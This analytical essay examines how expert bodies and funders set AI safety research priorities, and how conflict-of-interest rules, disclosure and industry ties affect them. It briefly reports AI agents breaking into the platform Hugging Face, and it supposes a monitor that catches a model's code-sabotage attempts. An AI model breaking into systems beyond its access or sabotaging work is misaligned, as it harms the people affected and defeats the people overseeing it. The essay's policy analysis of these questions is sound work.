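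The writers also restricted the choice by leaving out research on AI policy, although they write that scientific progress may not be the main bottleneck in managing AI risks. The participants could therefore compare interpretability with monitoring, but could not recommend shifting money from either to policy research. The geoengineering committee's task restricted its choices in a similar way.

The document also highlights "areas of mutual interest", where rival companies and countries can work together without giving up much competitive advantage. Examples include shared filters that remove instructions for biological weapons from training data, and a common system for reporting incidents. This is a sensible way to get American and Chinese developers to cooperate, but it biases the choice of research towards topics that no company minds.

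Still, two points in the text are evidence that the companies did not control it. Casper and Mindermann suggest research on ways for outside authorities to see more of how developers use their most capable models internally. They also write that market incentives failed to prevent some prominent incidents that researchers had predicted and knew how to mitigate. A developer that wanted a favorable report would probably have preferred to leave out both points.

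### The International AI Safety Report

The Singapore Consensus describes itself as a companion to the International AI Safety Report, which reviews the evidence and mostly leaves research priorities to others. The International Report is also much clearer about who decides. Under the rules in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), the chair has the final say on the scope, the choice of writers and the wording. The government wrote these rules for the first report and still referred readers to them in July 2025, when it announced the second report on its page *International AI Safety Report* (2024).

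The second report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, February 2026) describes how this works. More than 30 writers, led by Bengio, had "full discretion" over the content. Outside specialists read early drafts. A fuller draft then went to senior advisers, representatives of industry and civil society, and an advisory panel with nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. The industry reviewers included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The writers decided which comments to adopt, and neither companies nor governments had a veto.

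Some of the panel's members work for their governments. Canada's nominee is its chief science advisor, while Brazil's is a computer science professor, according to the list of members that accompanies the UK government's *International AI Safety Report*. Members' comments can affect the report. In Silicon Republic's *'The stakes are high'*, Ireland's panel member, Ciarán Seoighe, recalled that Ireland had objected to how early drafts of the first report dealt with human rights, and that the writers addressed this in later versions. The UK government maintains that there was "no industry or government influence over the content" of that report. This is hard to accept literally if an objection from a government's nominee led to a change. It makes more sense as a claim that no government could insist on a change, unlike at the IPCC, where governments have to approve the summary.

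#### Disagreement and disclosure

The 2024 rules give dissenters some protection. The chair first seeks agreement among the panel and then decides any remaining disputes. Members who still disagree with the near-final text can have their views noted in a footnote or an appendix. The Singapore Consensus does not describe such a right.

In the main text, Bengio and colleagues usually present a dispute by describing the competing positions. For example, they write that some economists expect new jobs to make up for those lost to AI, while others think widespread automation could greatly reduce employment and wages. Similarly, they present four scenarios for AI progress to 2030, ranging from stagnation to acceleration. They usually don't report how many experts hold each view. According to a disclaimer, the report does not necessarily represent the views of the chair or any individual contributor,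 so readers can't assume that all of the more than 100 contributors endorse each finding.

The rules also call for transparency about contributors' interests. The 2026 report lists the writers' affiliations, names its reviewers and puts an asterisk beside "industry-affiliated" references, meaning papers that a for-profit AI company published or that have more than half of their authors affiliated with one. The asterisks take little effort to add and let readers see at a glance how much of the evidence for a claim comes from developers. But they can miss many industry ties. A paper with four company authors and four academics gets no asterisk unless a company published it, and neither does a paper by a professor with a consulting contract.

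The report's pages on its contributors and process contain no declarations of individual interests. The UN's new panel has the same gap. In *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) criticise the panel for this and for not explaining how it chose and ranked its topics.

#### How an evidence review affects priorities

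The International AI Safety Report makes no policy recommendations, but it influences research priorities through the topics it covers. The 2025 edition covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects. For the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues dropped these topics and concentrated on "emerging risks" from the most capable systems. They reasoned that careful analysis is especially valuable where uncertainty is high, and that other bodies, including the UN panel, could cover the broader concerns. This division of labour is defensible, but the report also identifies evidence gaps to guide future research, and a funder who relies on it will now find far fewer gaps listed for privacy or bias. The team also publishes updates between editions, such as the November 2025 update by Bengio, Clare and colleagues in *International AI Safety Report*.

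The choice of scope matters more because the Singapore Consensus uses the report as a starting point. The two projects also share people. Bengio chairs the report and sits on the Singapore steering committee. Two of the three lead writers of the 2026 Singapore Consensus also worked on the 2026 International AI Safety Report, Stephen Casper as a writer and Sören Mindermann as an adviser. Russell and two other members of the Singapore committee were among the report's senior advisers.

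This overlap helps because the writers know the evidence well and don't have to assemble it twice. But if both documents recommend better safety evaluations, a funder should not count that as two independent groups reaching the same conclusion.

### The National Academies

The US National Academies have the most elaborate procedure of these bodies but have done little on alignment. Their two main 2025 studies of AI cover its effects on particular parts of society. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work*, which Congress requested in a 2020 law, deals with productivity, jobs and education. *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* looks at how biologists could use AI and whether someone could use it to make a biological weapon.

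The biology study shows what an academy committee can do well. The committee separated the steps in making a weapon and assessed which ones AI could help with. It judged that existing tools could design toxins and other fairly simple molecules but not a new virus. Only about six months after the study's release, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford University reported that they had used AI to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. This narrowed the gap the committee had described, but it did not refute the whole analysis, because the viruses were harmless to people and modelled on a known one.

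In 2026, the Academies chose a consultation on AI and cybersecurity instead of a full consensus study. They have not done a study on alignment, perhaps more because they depend on sponsors than because they lack interest. Federal agencies have obvious reasons to ask about employment or biological weapons because these fall within the duties of existing departments. No department has an equally clear duty to find out whether interpretability deserves more money than AI control.

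### Funders who choose projects

A funder has to rank research to decide which proposals to accept. In July 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, which is part of the British government, launched the Alignment Project with £15 million. Its partners included the Canadian AI Safety Institute, the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services, which offered computing power. Researchers could apply for grants of up to £1 million.

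The institute published a research agenda and invited proposals that fitted it. The agenda ranged from mathematical fields, such as complexity theory and game theory, to interpretability and AI control. The institute also appointed an expert advisory board, which included Bengio. In February 2026 the government announced that the fund had grown to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, and that the first grants would go to 60 projects in eight countries.

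The foundation Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, had done something similar in early 2025. It offered about $40 million for technical safety research in 21 areas and marked some as particular priorities. This rough ranking went further than either edition of the Singapore Consensus.

Funders can act faster than a consensus body because they don't need 100 people to accept a text. They can also back an unusual idea that most experts would vote down. But outsiders see only part of their reasoning, because a list of grants shows which projects won but not which ones they beat or how close the decision was. Company money can also create an institutional conflict of interest. OpenAI supplied about a fifth of the Alignment Project's £27 million, and the research could affect how governments and customers judge OpenAI's own models. The institute has to manage that conflict, though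 it doesn't make the grants biased.

### Has a consensus document moved any money?

Casper and Mindermann hope their document will inform research funding. No funder appears to have said publicly that it changed its budget because of the Singapore Consensus or the International AI Safety Report. Some officials may have used these documents privately, for instance to defend a programme they already wanted, but that would be very hard to detect from outside.

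The UK institute launched the Alignment Project less than three months after the first Singapore Consensus, and the two cover some of the same topics. But the institute had published its own list of priority research areas before the conference, and the planning committee used that list to write its draft, so at least some of the influence ran from the funder to the consensus document. The institute's staff also attended both Singapore conferences and help run the secretariat of the International AI Safety Report. When the institute funds what experts recommend, these connections make it hard to tell who persuaded whom.

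In a better test, a funder would write down its planned spending before reading a consensus document, then explain any changes. The document would also have to be specific enough to tell whether the funder followed it. The Academies' geoengineering committee named a sum, so anyone can check that Congress did not provide it. The Singapore Consensus names neither a sum nor an order of priority, so a government could fund almost any mix of safety research and still say it had followed the advice.

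## What do conflict-of-interest rules catch, and what do they miss?

Neither the Singapore Consensus nor the International AI Safety Report publishes its contributors' financial interests. The US National Academies have had a legal duty to ask about such interests since 1997, and critics have repeatedly searched their committees for ties the Academies did not report. The Academies' record is therefore useful for judging how well conflict-of-interest rules work.

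### The law and the Academies' policy

The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 regulates committees of outsiders that advise the US government. The Academies maintained that it did not cover their committees, but a federal appeals court ruled otherwise in early 1997. According to GAO's *Federal Research* (1998), a report by Congress's auditors, the Academies then asked Congress for relief because they feared that agencies would gain a say over appointments, and that open deliberations would stifle debate and deter potential members. Congress responded with the *Federal Advisory Committee Act Amendments of 1997* (1997), which removed academy committees from the act's definition of an advisory committee and gave them a separate section.

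That section, now in the U.S. Code as *Requirements relating to National Academy of Sciences*, forbids federal agencies to use a committee's advice unless the Academy followed certain steps. The Academy must make its "best efforts" to ensure that no member has a relevant conflict of interest, unless it decides the conflict is unavoidable and promptly discloses it publicly. It must also make its best efforts to ensure that the committee is fairly balanced, "as determined by the Academy". The section does not define a conflict of interest, so Congress left most of the important judgements to the Academy.

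The National Academies revised their conflict-of-interest policy in September 2021, and their *Confidential Conflict of Interest and Disclosure Form*, last revised in January 2025, explains the current rules. With rare exceptions, people cannot join a committee if they have a current financial interest that its work could affect "directly and predictably". This covers shares, patents, and a current job, directorship or paid consultancy with an affected organisation. Assets worth less than $15,000 do not count, but there is no minimum for pay. Research funding is exempt if the funder awarded it on merit and did not restrict the work or its publication.

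Past ties do not disqualify anyone, but the National Academies disclose any paid role a member had with an affected organisation in the last five years, both when they announce the committee and in the report. They do the same with publications and public statements from those years that take a position on a central issue. This is a big change from the Academies' *Policy on Committee Composition and Balance and Conflicts of Interest* (2003), which covered only current interests and kept most of what members declared confidential. Disclosure is still incomplete, since the National Academy of Sciences' *NAS Council Policy Statement on Objectivity, Independence, and Excellence* (2024) describes disclosing funding and relationships across all activities as a goal.

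The 2003 policy also distinguishes a conflict from a bias. A conflict requires an interest, ordinarily financial, that the committee's work could directly affect. A bias is a view that a person holds for mainly intellectual reasons or because of close ties to a group. The Academies disqualify people for bias only if they seem unwilling to consider other evidence.

Disclosure forms cannot reveal a committee's lack of balance, because each form describes one person. According to the Animal Welfare Institute, three of the four specific questions given to the committee on research with monkeys and other primates concerned methods that don't use animals, but only three of its 13 members had expertise in those methods. The committee would have been short of that expertise even if every member had filled in the form honestly.

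The distinction matters especially when a committee sets research priorities. In 2003 the Academies thought such studies were often too broad to raise a conflict, so a professor could help set priorities for a field in which their own university did research. They wanted more careful checks if a committee faced a specific choice, such as "telescope A versus telescope B". A panel that ranks specific research agendas is closer to the telescope case. Its advice is more useful to a funder than a broad list would be, but its members also have more to gain or lose.

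### What the critics counted

In 2016 the Academies used about 5,500 experts on their panels and found a relevant conflict in only 14 of them, an official told The Chronicle of Higher Education. That is about one in 400. Outsiders who have examined particular committees report far higher rates.

The best-known count concerns a 2016 report on genetically engineered crops. Krimsky and Schwab, in *Conflicts of interest among committee members* (2017), concluded that six of the committee's 20 members had financial conflicts and that the Academies had disclosed none of them. They counted a member who met any of six criteria:

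- holding a patent or patent application on an engineered crop or a process for making one;
- owning shares in a company with a financial stake in such crops;
- serving on such a company's advisory committee;
- receiving research money or supplies from such a company, other than donated seeds;
- working for such a company, or for a nonprofit that gets most of its money from one;
- consulting for such a company.

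The study began in late 2014. To include ties from up to three years earlier, it covered CVs, patent records, news articles and the disclosures in members' journal papers from 2012 to 2016. Five members had received research money from companies, five had patents or patent applications, and four had both. No member met any of the other criteria.

Unlike the Academies' test at the time, Krimsky and Schwab's counted past ties and shareholdings of $10,000 or less. These differences explain very little of the gap, because Krimsky and Schwab found no shareholdings and judged that five of the six members had patents or company funding while on the committee. A likelier explanation is that the Academies counted an interest only if the committee's work could directly affect it. A broad review of crop engineering might help or hurt the whole industry without clearly affecting any one patent.

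The count also treats very different ties alike. One member is included only because of old patents that belong to a University of Wisconsin foundation. Another is included because Scotts, a lawn-care company, helped pay for research behind a 2012 paper. That paper reported that an engineered grass growing wild had crossed with a grass of another genus, which was not good publicity for the product. Still, all the ties were to organisations with an interest in promoting crop engineering, so the complaint about balance is reasonable even if no single tie mattered much.

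Krimsky and Schwab declared their own commitments in the paper. Krimsky, a Tufts University professor, was an unpaid board member of the Council for Responsible Genetics, a public-interest group. Schwab worked for Food & Water Watch, a group that campaigns against engineered crops. Neither tie would count under their six criteria, which leave out ideological positions. But under the Academies' present rules, a committee member with Schwab's job would have to disclose it, because the group had taken a public position on the issue.

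The National Academies (2017) defended their 2016 report on GMO crops and said it was "unfair and disingenuous" to replace their definition of a conflict with somebody else's. They pointed out that they had posted the funding sources of hundreds of the report's references. The committee added, in a letter partly reprinted in the Genetic Literacy Project's *National Academies of Sciences rebuke claim 2016 GMO crops report 'tainted'*, that leaders of 15 academic societies had examined and supported the report. Less than two months after their first reply, though, the Academies agreed to review their conflict-of-interest policy. Taylor's *National Academies Revise Conflict of Interest Policy* describes how they also began printing recognised conflicts in their reports, after years of posting them only online.

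Krimsky and Schwab did not test whether the ties had changed the report, which largely cleared engineered crops of causing health or environmental problems. Twenty scientists with no ties to industry might have reached the same conclusions from the same evidence.

The 2021 report on wasted drugs, whose advice suited drug makers, raises more suspicion. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, found that the report left out current or past financial ties to drug companies for at least seven of the committee's 14 members. The Academies had disclosed conflicts for two others and called them unavoidable, so at least nine members had ties. One member was an expert witness, at $875 an hour, for Merck, which sold drugs in oversized vials. The 2003 policy already listed expert-witness work among the interests to check, so a gap in the written rules can't fully explain the missing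 disclosures. POGO did not show that members without ties would have given different advice, but readers had good reason to want to know about the ties.

The evidence on the pain-medicine panel is weaker. In 2011 the Institute of Medicine, then part of the Academies, argued for wider access to pain relief in a report published while opioid abuse was rising. According to press investigations that POGO cites, nine of the panel's 19 members had ties to makers of opioid painkillers within three years of working on the report. An Academies spokesman told reporters that "we fully stand behind that committee and its report", according to the bioethics news site BioEdge. Pain specialists are more likely than other doctors to have worked with these companies, and probably also more likely to think that doctors undertreat pain, so we can't use the count to separate the effect of the money from the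 effect of the specialty.

An older count, in *Ensuring Independence and Objectivity at the National Academies* (Goozner and Maudlin 2006), covers many more committees. Goozner and Maudlin examined 21 committees for the Center for Science in the Public Interest, a health-advocacy group. They found that at least 56 of the 320 members (18 percent) had had a financial tie in the previous five years to a company or industry with a stake in their committee's study. They also counted 66 members with pro-industry positions and only nine with close links to environmental or public-interest groups. The committees were not chosen at random, and most dealt with health or environmental regulation, so the 18 percent is not a reliable estimate for the Academies as a whole.

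Goozner and Maudlin also found that Academies staff relied on what members told them and did no background checks. In 2004, for example, the Academies assured critics that a member of a committee on perchlorate, a chemical in rocket fuel, no longer worked for the industry. He had to resign after military contractors released a report on perchlorate that he had helped write. Congress's auditors found disclosure forms on file for 93 percent of the members they sampled in 1998, but they were checking whether members had filed the forms, not whether the answers were complete.

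Goozner acknowledged to Schmidt (2006), in *Research Issues*, that he had found no evidence that industry ties altered the Academies' conclusions, but he wondered whether the ties made committees less bold. His method could not test that, because doing so would require comparing similar committees with and without ties.

### Do financial ties change results?

Medical researchers have been able to make that kind of comparison. In 2017 Andreas Lundh and colleagues published a review for Cochrane, a network that compiles medical evidence, combining 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and devices with other studies. Sponsored studies were 27 percent more likely to report favourable results on whether a treatment worked and 34 percent more likely to reach favourable conclusions. The first figure means that if 50 out of 100 independent studies had favourable results, about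 64 out of 100 sponsored ones would.

Standard measures of study quality did not explain the difference. Companies may choose a weak treatment for comparison, leave disappointing results unpublished, or sponsor trials of drugs that already look promising. The last would produce a difference without any bias in the research. The review also found that the conclusions of sponsored studies matched their results less often than those of other studies, which is harder to explain without bias.

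A company that designs a trial also has far more control than one whose consultant sits on a committee. Camilla Hansen Nejstgaard and colleagues studied the committee case, which is more relevant here, in a 2020 systematic review in the *BMJ*. Advisory committee reports were about 20 percent more likely to favour a drug or device when there were financial conflicts, but the data were consistent with anything from no difference to an increase of 45 percent. The estimate for clinical guidelines was similar and even less certain.

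In 2006 Peter Lurie and colleagues recalculated votes on the panels that advise the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) without the members who had conflicts. Support for the drug would usually have been slightly lower, but the majority would not have changed at any meeting. Genevieve Pham-Kanter reported in 2014 that members with ties only to the company whose drug was under review voted for it about 63 percent of the time, compared with 52 percent for members overall. Members who also had ties to competitors did not show this tendency.

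A tilt of this size would not usually overturn a lopsided vote on whether a drug works. It could matter more on a panel that ranks research agendas, because several agendas may have nearly equal support and a vote or two could decide which ones get funded.

### Does disclosure help?

Disclosure is supposed to let readers discount biased advice. In 2005 Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested whether it does, using 147 students and jars of coins. Students acting as estimators saw each jar briefly from a distance and guessed its value, earning more for accurate guesses. Each estimator received a suggestion from an adviser who had examined the jar closely and knew the range its value fell in.

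Some advisers earned more if the estimator's guess was accurate, and others earned more if it was too high. The experimenters disclosed the incentive for high guesses to half of the estimators whose advisers had it. Advisers paid for accuracy suggested about $16.50 on average, those with a hidden incentive to push the guess up suggested about $20, and those with a disclosed incentive to do so suggested about $24. The estimators' average guesses in the three groups were roughly $14, $17 and $18.

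The estimators discounted the advice more after the disclosure, but by less than $3, while the advisers had raised their suggestions by $4. As a result, the estimators earned less and the advisers earned more. Cain and his colleagues suggest that some advisers exaggerated to offset the discount they expected, and that others felt free to exaggerate because they had given fair warning.

The same three researchers found the effect again in 2011, in experiments that included advice on house prices. Sunita Sah, Loewenstein and Cain then reported in 2013 that people trusted advice less after the adviser disclosed a conflict but felt more pressure to follow it, because rejecting it would look like accusing the adviser of bias. The pressure eased when a third party made the disclosure or when people could decide in private. These findings favour printing members' interests in a report over relying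 on members to announce them in person.

Experts may not make good use of disclosures. In a randomised trial at a medical journal, published in 2019 by Leslie John and colleagues, some reviewers saw the authors' conflict-of-interest declarations and others did not. Across nearly 1,500 manuscripts, the declarations made no detectable difference to the reviewers' scores. The reviewers may have thought the conflicts unimportant, or they may not have known how much to adjust for them. Someone who reads that a committee member consulted for a company four years ago also has to guess how much to discount that member's judgement.

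Disclosure can still help by discouraging people from taking on conflicts. Sah and Loewenstein found in 2014 that advisers who could choose whether to accept a conflict often turned it down if they had to disclose it. But this works only when people can still refuse the conflict, and a committee member cannot refuse a consultancy they took on last year.

### What to do with a conflicted expert

The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, judges whether substances and exposures cause cancer. If it needs an expert who has a conflict of interest, it can appoint that person as an "invited specialist". Invited specialists contribute to the discussions and may write background text, for instance on how much of a chemical is produced. They cannot chair a group, draft anything that describes or interprets the cancer data, or take part in the final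 evaluation. Other common remedies for conflicts of interest give the expert either more influence than this or less.

| Remedy | Joins the discussion? | Drafts and decides? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Yes | Yes | Readers don't know how much to discount |
| Recusal | Not on the affected matter | Not on the affected matter | Works badly when options compete |
| Exclusion | Only as an outside witness | No | The committee may lose knowledge it needs |
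| Invited specialist | Yes | Background text only | The expert can still sway the others |

Recusal works best when a committee makes separate decisions. Under their 2003 policy, the National Academies could let an expert with a conflict join a panel reviewing grant applications if the expert stayed out of decisions on the affected ones, and staff kept a public record of this. The *Policy on Composition and Balance and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) now requires recusal on the boards that oversee the Academies' programmes, but not on study committees. One programme board, which helped oversee the crops report, had a member from Monsanto. A ranking is harder to split into separate decisions, because researchers who leave the room while a panel discusses their own agenda can still improve its position by marking down competing agendas.

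The Academies object to wider exclusion mainly because they would lose expertise. Their spokesman told Schmidt that the five-year test in the 2006 count would make it nearly impossible to recruit qualified members. The FDA's experience gives this some support. In 2007 Congress limited how many conflicted experts the agency could allow onto its advisory panels, then lifted the limit in 2012 after officials complained of vacant seats. For *Toward Equitable Innovation in Health and Medicine* (2023), the National Academies used their own exception to keep four members with conflicts, including an IBM researcher and an executive at a subsidiary of Google's parent company, Alphabet. In each case they said they could find no one else available with the same expertise and no conflict.

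POGO would exclude far more people. It wants the Academies to disqualify anyone who has had a relevant tie in the past ten years, unless the Academies publicly justify an exception, and to drop the exemption for merit-based research funding. This would catch ties that people now only have to disclose. It could also keep someone off a committee because of a nine-year-old grant, and there is little evidence that such an old tie affects anyone's judgement.

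A committee does need to hear from conflicted experts, but it can do so without giving them a vote. They can testify at an open meeting or comment on a draft. However, witnesses leave before the private deliberations, so they cannot correct a mistake that comes up later. Invited specialists attend the deliberations and can correct such mistakes, which makes the role a good compromise when only a few people understand a subject.

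Making a conflicted expert an invited specialist instead of a full member doesn't remove their influence. At IARC's 2015 meeting on the weedkiller glyphosate, the invited specialist was Christopher Portier, a retired government scientist who worked part-time for the Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group. The working group classified glyphosate as probably carcinogenic, and critics accused Portier of steering it towards that result, although he had no part in the final evaluation. Nobody appears to have tested whether this arrangement changes committees' conclusions.

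All four remedies deal mainly with interests that an expert already has, but someone who helps set research priorities may later apply for the resulting funding. The 2003 policy required members of committees that designed grant programmes to declare whether they or their employers wanted to apply. The Academies passed these declarations to the sponsor, which could restrict their eligibility. In a small field, such restrictions could keep some of the best researchers from applying or from joining the panel.

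## Why are conflicts of interest harder to avoid in AI safety?

Medicine and crop science employ so many researchers that the National Academies can often replace a candidate who has a conflict of interest. AI safety is a much smaller field. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, one researcher's estimate, puts it at about 600 full-time technical workers and 500 non-technical workers. A panel on alignment research would have to draw most of its members from those 600, many of whom work for AI developers, depend on them for funding or access to models, or may want a job with them later.

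### The ties that matter

| Tie | How it could tilt a ranking |
|---|---|
| Salary and shares from a developer | Against research that could delay a product or justify stricter rules |
| Research grants | Toward the agenda the grant pays for |
| Computing credits | Toward experiments that need a lot of computing power |
| Early access to models | Away from criticism that could end the access |
| Expected future jobs | Toward the agendas that developers hire for |
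| Money from philanthropists who hold shares in developers | Toward safety work that leaves the developers' business intact |

Shares are probably the largest of these interests. Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, and many of its employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until next spring, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026). Any of them who joined a panel this winter could lose a great deal of money if the panel persuaded governments to slow down AI releases.

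Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, left the foundation Open Philanthropy in 2025 to help design the character of Anthropic's model Claude. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he wrote that this conflict of interest was real but that he planned to accept the shares for now, partly because of how much he could donate. In the comments, an Anthropic employee wrote that shares accounted for only a tiny part of their bias, compared with their social circle and a secure, high-status job. Another commenter replied that people don't notice everything that influences them. Both points are plausible, and a disclosure form can only address the shares.

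A disclosure form also cannot easily record a job that someone only hopes to get. Carlsmith had spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), the largest funder of AI safety. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded it, also works at Anthropic. Junior researchers follow similar paths. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) cites a report by MATS, a training programme that Coefficient Giving supports, that 80 percent of MATS alumni go on to work in AI safety and security, some at AI companies.

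An evaluator that refuses AI developers' money still depends on them for access to models. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, takes no money from AI companies or their executives. But as *Who Funds the Watchdogs* points out, outside evaluators can test a model before its release only if the developer lets them.

### How much of the field depends on industry?

Companies account for a larger share of AI model building than of research publishing. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts 95 notable models from 2025, of which companies alone produced 87 and universities alone produced one. Developers released 80 of the 95 without the training code.

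The figures for publications are lower. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) found that large technology companies funded 0.6 percent of papers at top AI conferences in 1998 and 9 percent in 2022, though the share had fallen since 2020. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) found that papers with at least one industry author had become less common at five conferences since a peak between 2018 and 2021. These declines may not mean that companies have lost influence, since they may be publishing less of their work.

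Counts that include wider ties are higher. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025) found a conflict of interest in about one in three peer-reviewed papers on natural language processing, the field that produced chatbots. It takes no position on whether those conflicts harmed the research. None of these figures is specific to alignment, where the share could be higher because Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all have their own safety teams.

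Joint statements by experts have the same problem. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) examined a 2024 article in which 17 researchers set out how governments should base AI policy on evidence. The article did not disclose that five of them had ties to companies. One was Meta's vice president of AI research, and others had co-founded AI companies. These positions were public, but a policymaker reading the article would have had to look them up.

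### Almost every qualified judge has an agenda

Intellectual commitment affects a ranking more directly than any of the financial ties. For example, most people who know enough to judge interpretability research chose to spend their careers on it. They presumably chose it because they thought it was promising, so they favoured it before anyone paid them to work on it.

Suppose a panel of twelve has six interpretability researchers, three who work on AI control and three who work on scalable oversight. If everyone ranks their own research agenda first, interpretability wins with six votes to three for each of the others. The organisers would have decided the result by choosing whom to invite, even if all twelve members were honest and owned no shares. Checking published results would do less to correct this than it would in a review of evidence.

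If every expert with a conflict of interest recused themselves, almost no one would be left, and bringing in outsiders would solve only part of the problem. A machine-learning professor with no stake in alignment may know little about the competing research agendas, or may think the dangers those agendas address are far-fetched, which is also a prior commitment.

Researchers on rival agendas may also share assumptions that none of them would think to declare. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes how people worried about existential risk from AI built their own intellectual community outside the universities. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* traces how career advice, web forums, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions spread the same ideas through that community. A panel could be evenly balanced between interpretability and control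 researchers and still include nobody who doubts that the scenarios motivating both agendas are the right ones to plan for.

### Do safety funders shape the field as much as companies do?

Some critics think philanthropists influence AI safety research at least as much as the developers do. Coefficient expected to recommend about $1 billion in AI grants in 2026 from its main donors, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, according to its recruitment post *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*. Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, another large safety donor, were both early investors in Anthropic.

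Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient of refusing to fund her organisation "because they serve Anthropic's interests", according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* Coefficient is also Transformer's main funder. *EA as a Moloch nobody chose* makes a broader argument that doesn't depend on bad faith. Anthropic's staff share friends, advisers, sources of information and a financial interest in the company, so their donations could favour safety work that is compatible with Anthropic's plans even if they disagree about a lot. The essay presents this as a testable prediction.

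Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, gave the funders' reply to Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. He said organisations such as Redwood Research, which received $36 million from Coefficient in late 2025, would not exist without philanthropy. Redwood was one of the two outside groups OpenAI brought in after its AI agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026. Berger added that government institutes have struggled to keep staff and that companies should not regulate themselves. He also said Coefficient is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation".

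In its 2025 appeal for other donors, Coefficient acknowledged that AI safety funding was concentrated in it and its main donors' foundation, and that they had blind spots. For example, it said it had been slow to expand its funding for technical safety research and was glad that a smaller fund had moved sooner. Many of its grantees also want to get less than half of their money from any one source.

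The history of particular agendas suggests that both companies and funders matter. *A genealogy of AI safety*, one person's dataset of 323 events since 2005, includes agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealised decision-makers. Work on it declined after 2021, as donors came to prefer experiments on real language models. This shows that donors had influence, though their preference may have been right. The dataset records only about $1 million in grants for interpretability, yet the number of papers a year rose from roughly 34 in 2020 to 657 in 2025, and developers' own laboratories did some of the best-known work. An agenda can apparently grow with little philanthropic money if companies want it, but depends on donors if companies ignore it.

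The same dataset shows government funding overtaking philanthropy around 2023, which would weaken the charge. But it lists only about $764 million in individual grants over two decades, less than Coefficient expected to recommend for AI in 2026 alone. The comparison is rough, because Coefficient's figure may include AI work other than safety and the dataset misses some money. Even so, the gap makes it hard to believe that governments now give more than philanthropy.

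Company wealth is becoming philanthropic wealth, which makes corporate and philanthropic influence harder to separate. Anthropic's seven founders have promised to give away 80 percent of their shares, worth $112 billion at the company's listing price. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) also commits 5 percent of the company's shares to a fund that Anthropic owns, and raises the possibility of large donations to nonprofits. The OpenAI Foundation holds a large stake in OpenAI, and *AI safety funder bulletin* notes that one of OpenAI's co-founders runs the foundation's AI resilience team.

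TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* points out that the budget for checking AI companies will increasingly rise and fall with their share prices. A panel member whose laboratory depends on donations tied to those prices has an indirect interest in them, though most disclosure forms would record only a grant from a charity.

### What should a panel do with a developer's tests?

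Even a panel with no conflicted members would need evidence from developers, because nobody else can run large numbers of tests on an unreleased model. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes how technology companies can skew the evidence without faking anything. They can publish only favorable results, design studies that are unlikely to find harm, and fund academics who already agree with them. Company researchers usually need permission to publish and have signed confidentiality agreements.

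Meta's researchers have used different statistical standards when studying Facebook's benefits and its possible harms. In a study of benefits for well-being, they counted an effect as significant if there was less than a 10 percent chance of seeing one that large by luck. Studies of possible harm around the 2020 US election, which they did with outsiders, used a stricter method. Leaving the platform appeared to reduce votes for Donald Trump by 2.6 percent. The chance of seeing an effect that large by luck was 1.5 percent before adjusting for the number of outcomes tested and 7.6 percent afterward. The result was therefore not significant under the stricter method, but it would have been under the standard used for well-being. This doesn't prove manipulation, because researchers who test many outcomes at once should make such an adjustment. But a reader who saw only the two conclusions would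 not know that the standards differed.

European regulators have had to decide how to treat company studies of glyphosate, the weedkiller that IARC classified as probably carcinogenic in March 2015. That November, the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) concluded that glyphosate was "unlikely to pose a carcinogenic hazard to humans". Many people took the disagreement to mean that one agency must be wrong or corrupt.

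The agencies had different tasks. IARC assesses whether something can cause cancer at some level of exposure (hazard), not how likely people are to get cancer from the amounts they actually encounter (risk). EFSA was advising on whether glyphosate should stay on the European market, so it also had to work out how much people could safely consume. That explains only part of the difference between their conclusions, since EFSA's was about hazard too. IARC also considered commercial weedkillers that mix glyphosate with other chemicals, while EFSA concentrated on glyphosate itself.

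IARC and EFSA also considered different studies. IARC uses only publicly available evidence, mainly published papers, so it could not fully use several long animal experiments. EFSA also used unpublished studies that manufacturers had paid for and submitted, some of which outside scientists could not check. Publication doesn't guarantee independence either. In 2025 a journal retracted an influential review from 2000 that had found glyphosate safe, citing concerns that employees of Monsanto, which made glyphosate, had helped to write the review without credit.

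Since March 2021, the European Union has required companies seeking approval to notify EFSA of their safety studies before starting them, which makes it harder to quietly drop a study if the results are bad. EFSA also publishes the studies, except for confidential details.

Suppose an alignment panel is deciding whether AI control deserves more money, and a developer reports an unpublished result that its new monitoring system catches 95 percent of a model's attempts to sabotage code. If the panel followed IARC's rule, it would ignore the result and might rank research on the basis of last year's models. If it followed EFSA's 2015 practice, it would accept the figure, but the public couldn't check how many other monitoring systems had failed or whether the sabotage attempts were easy to spot.

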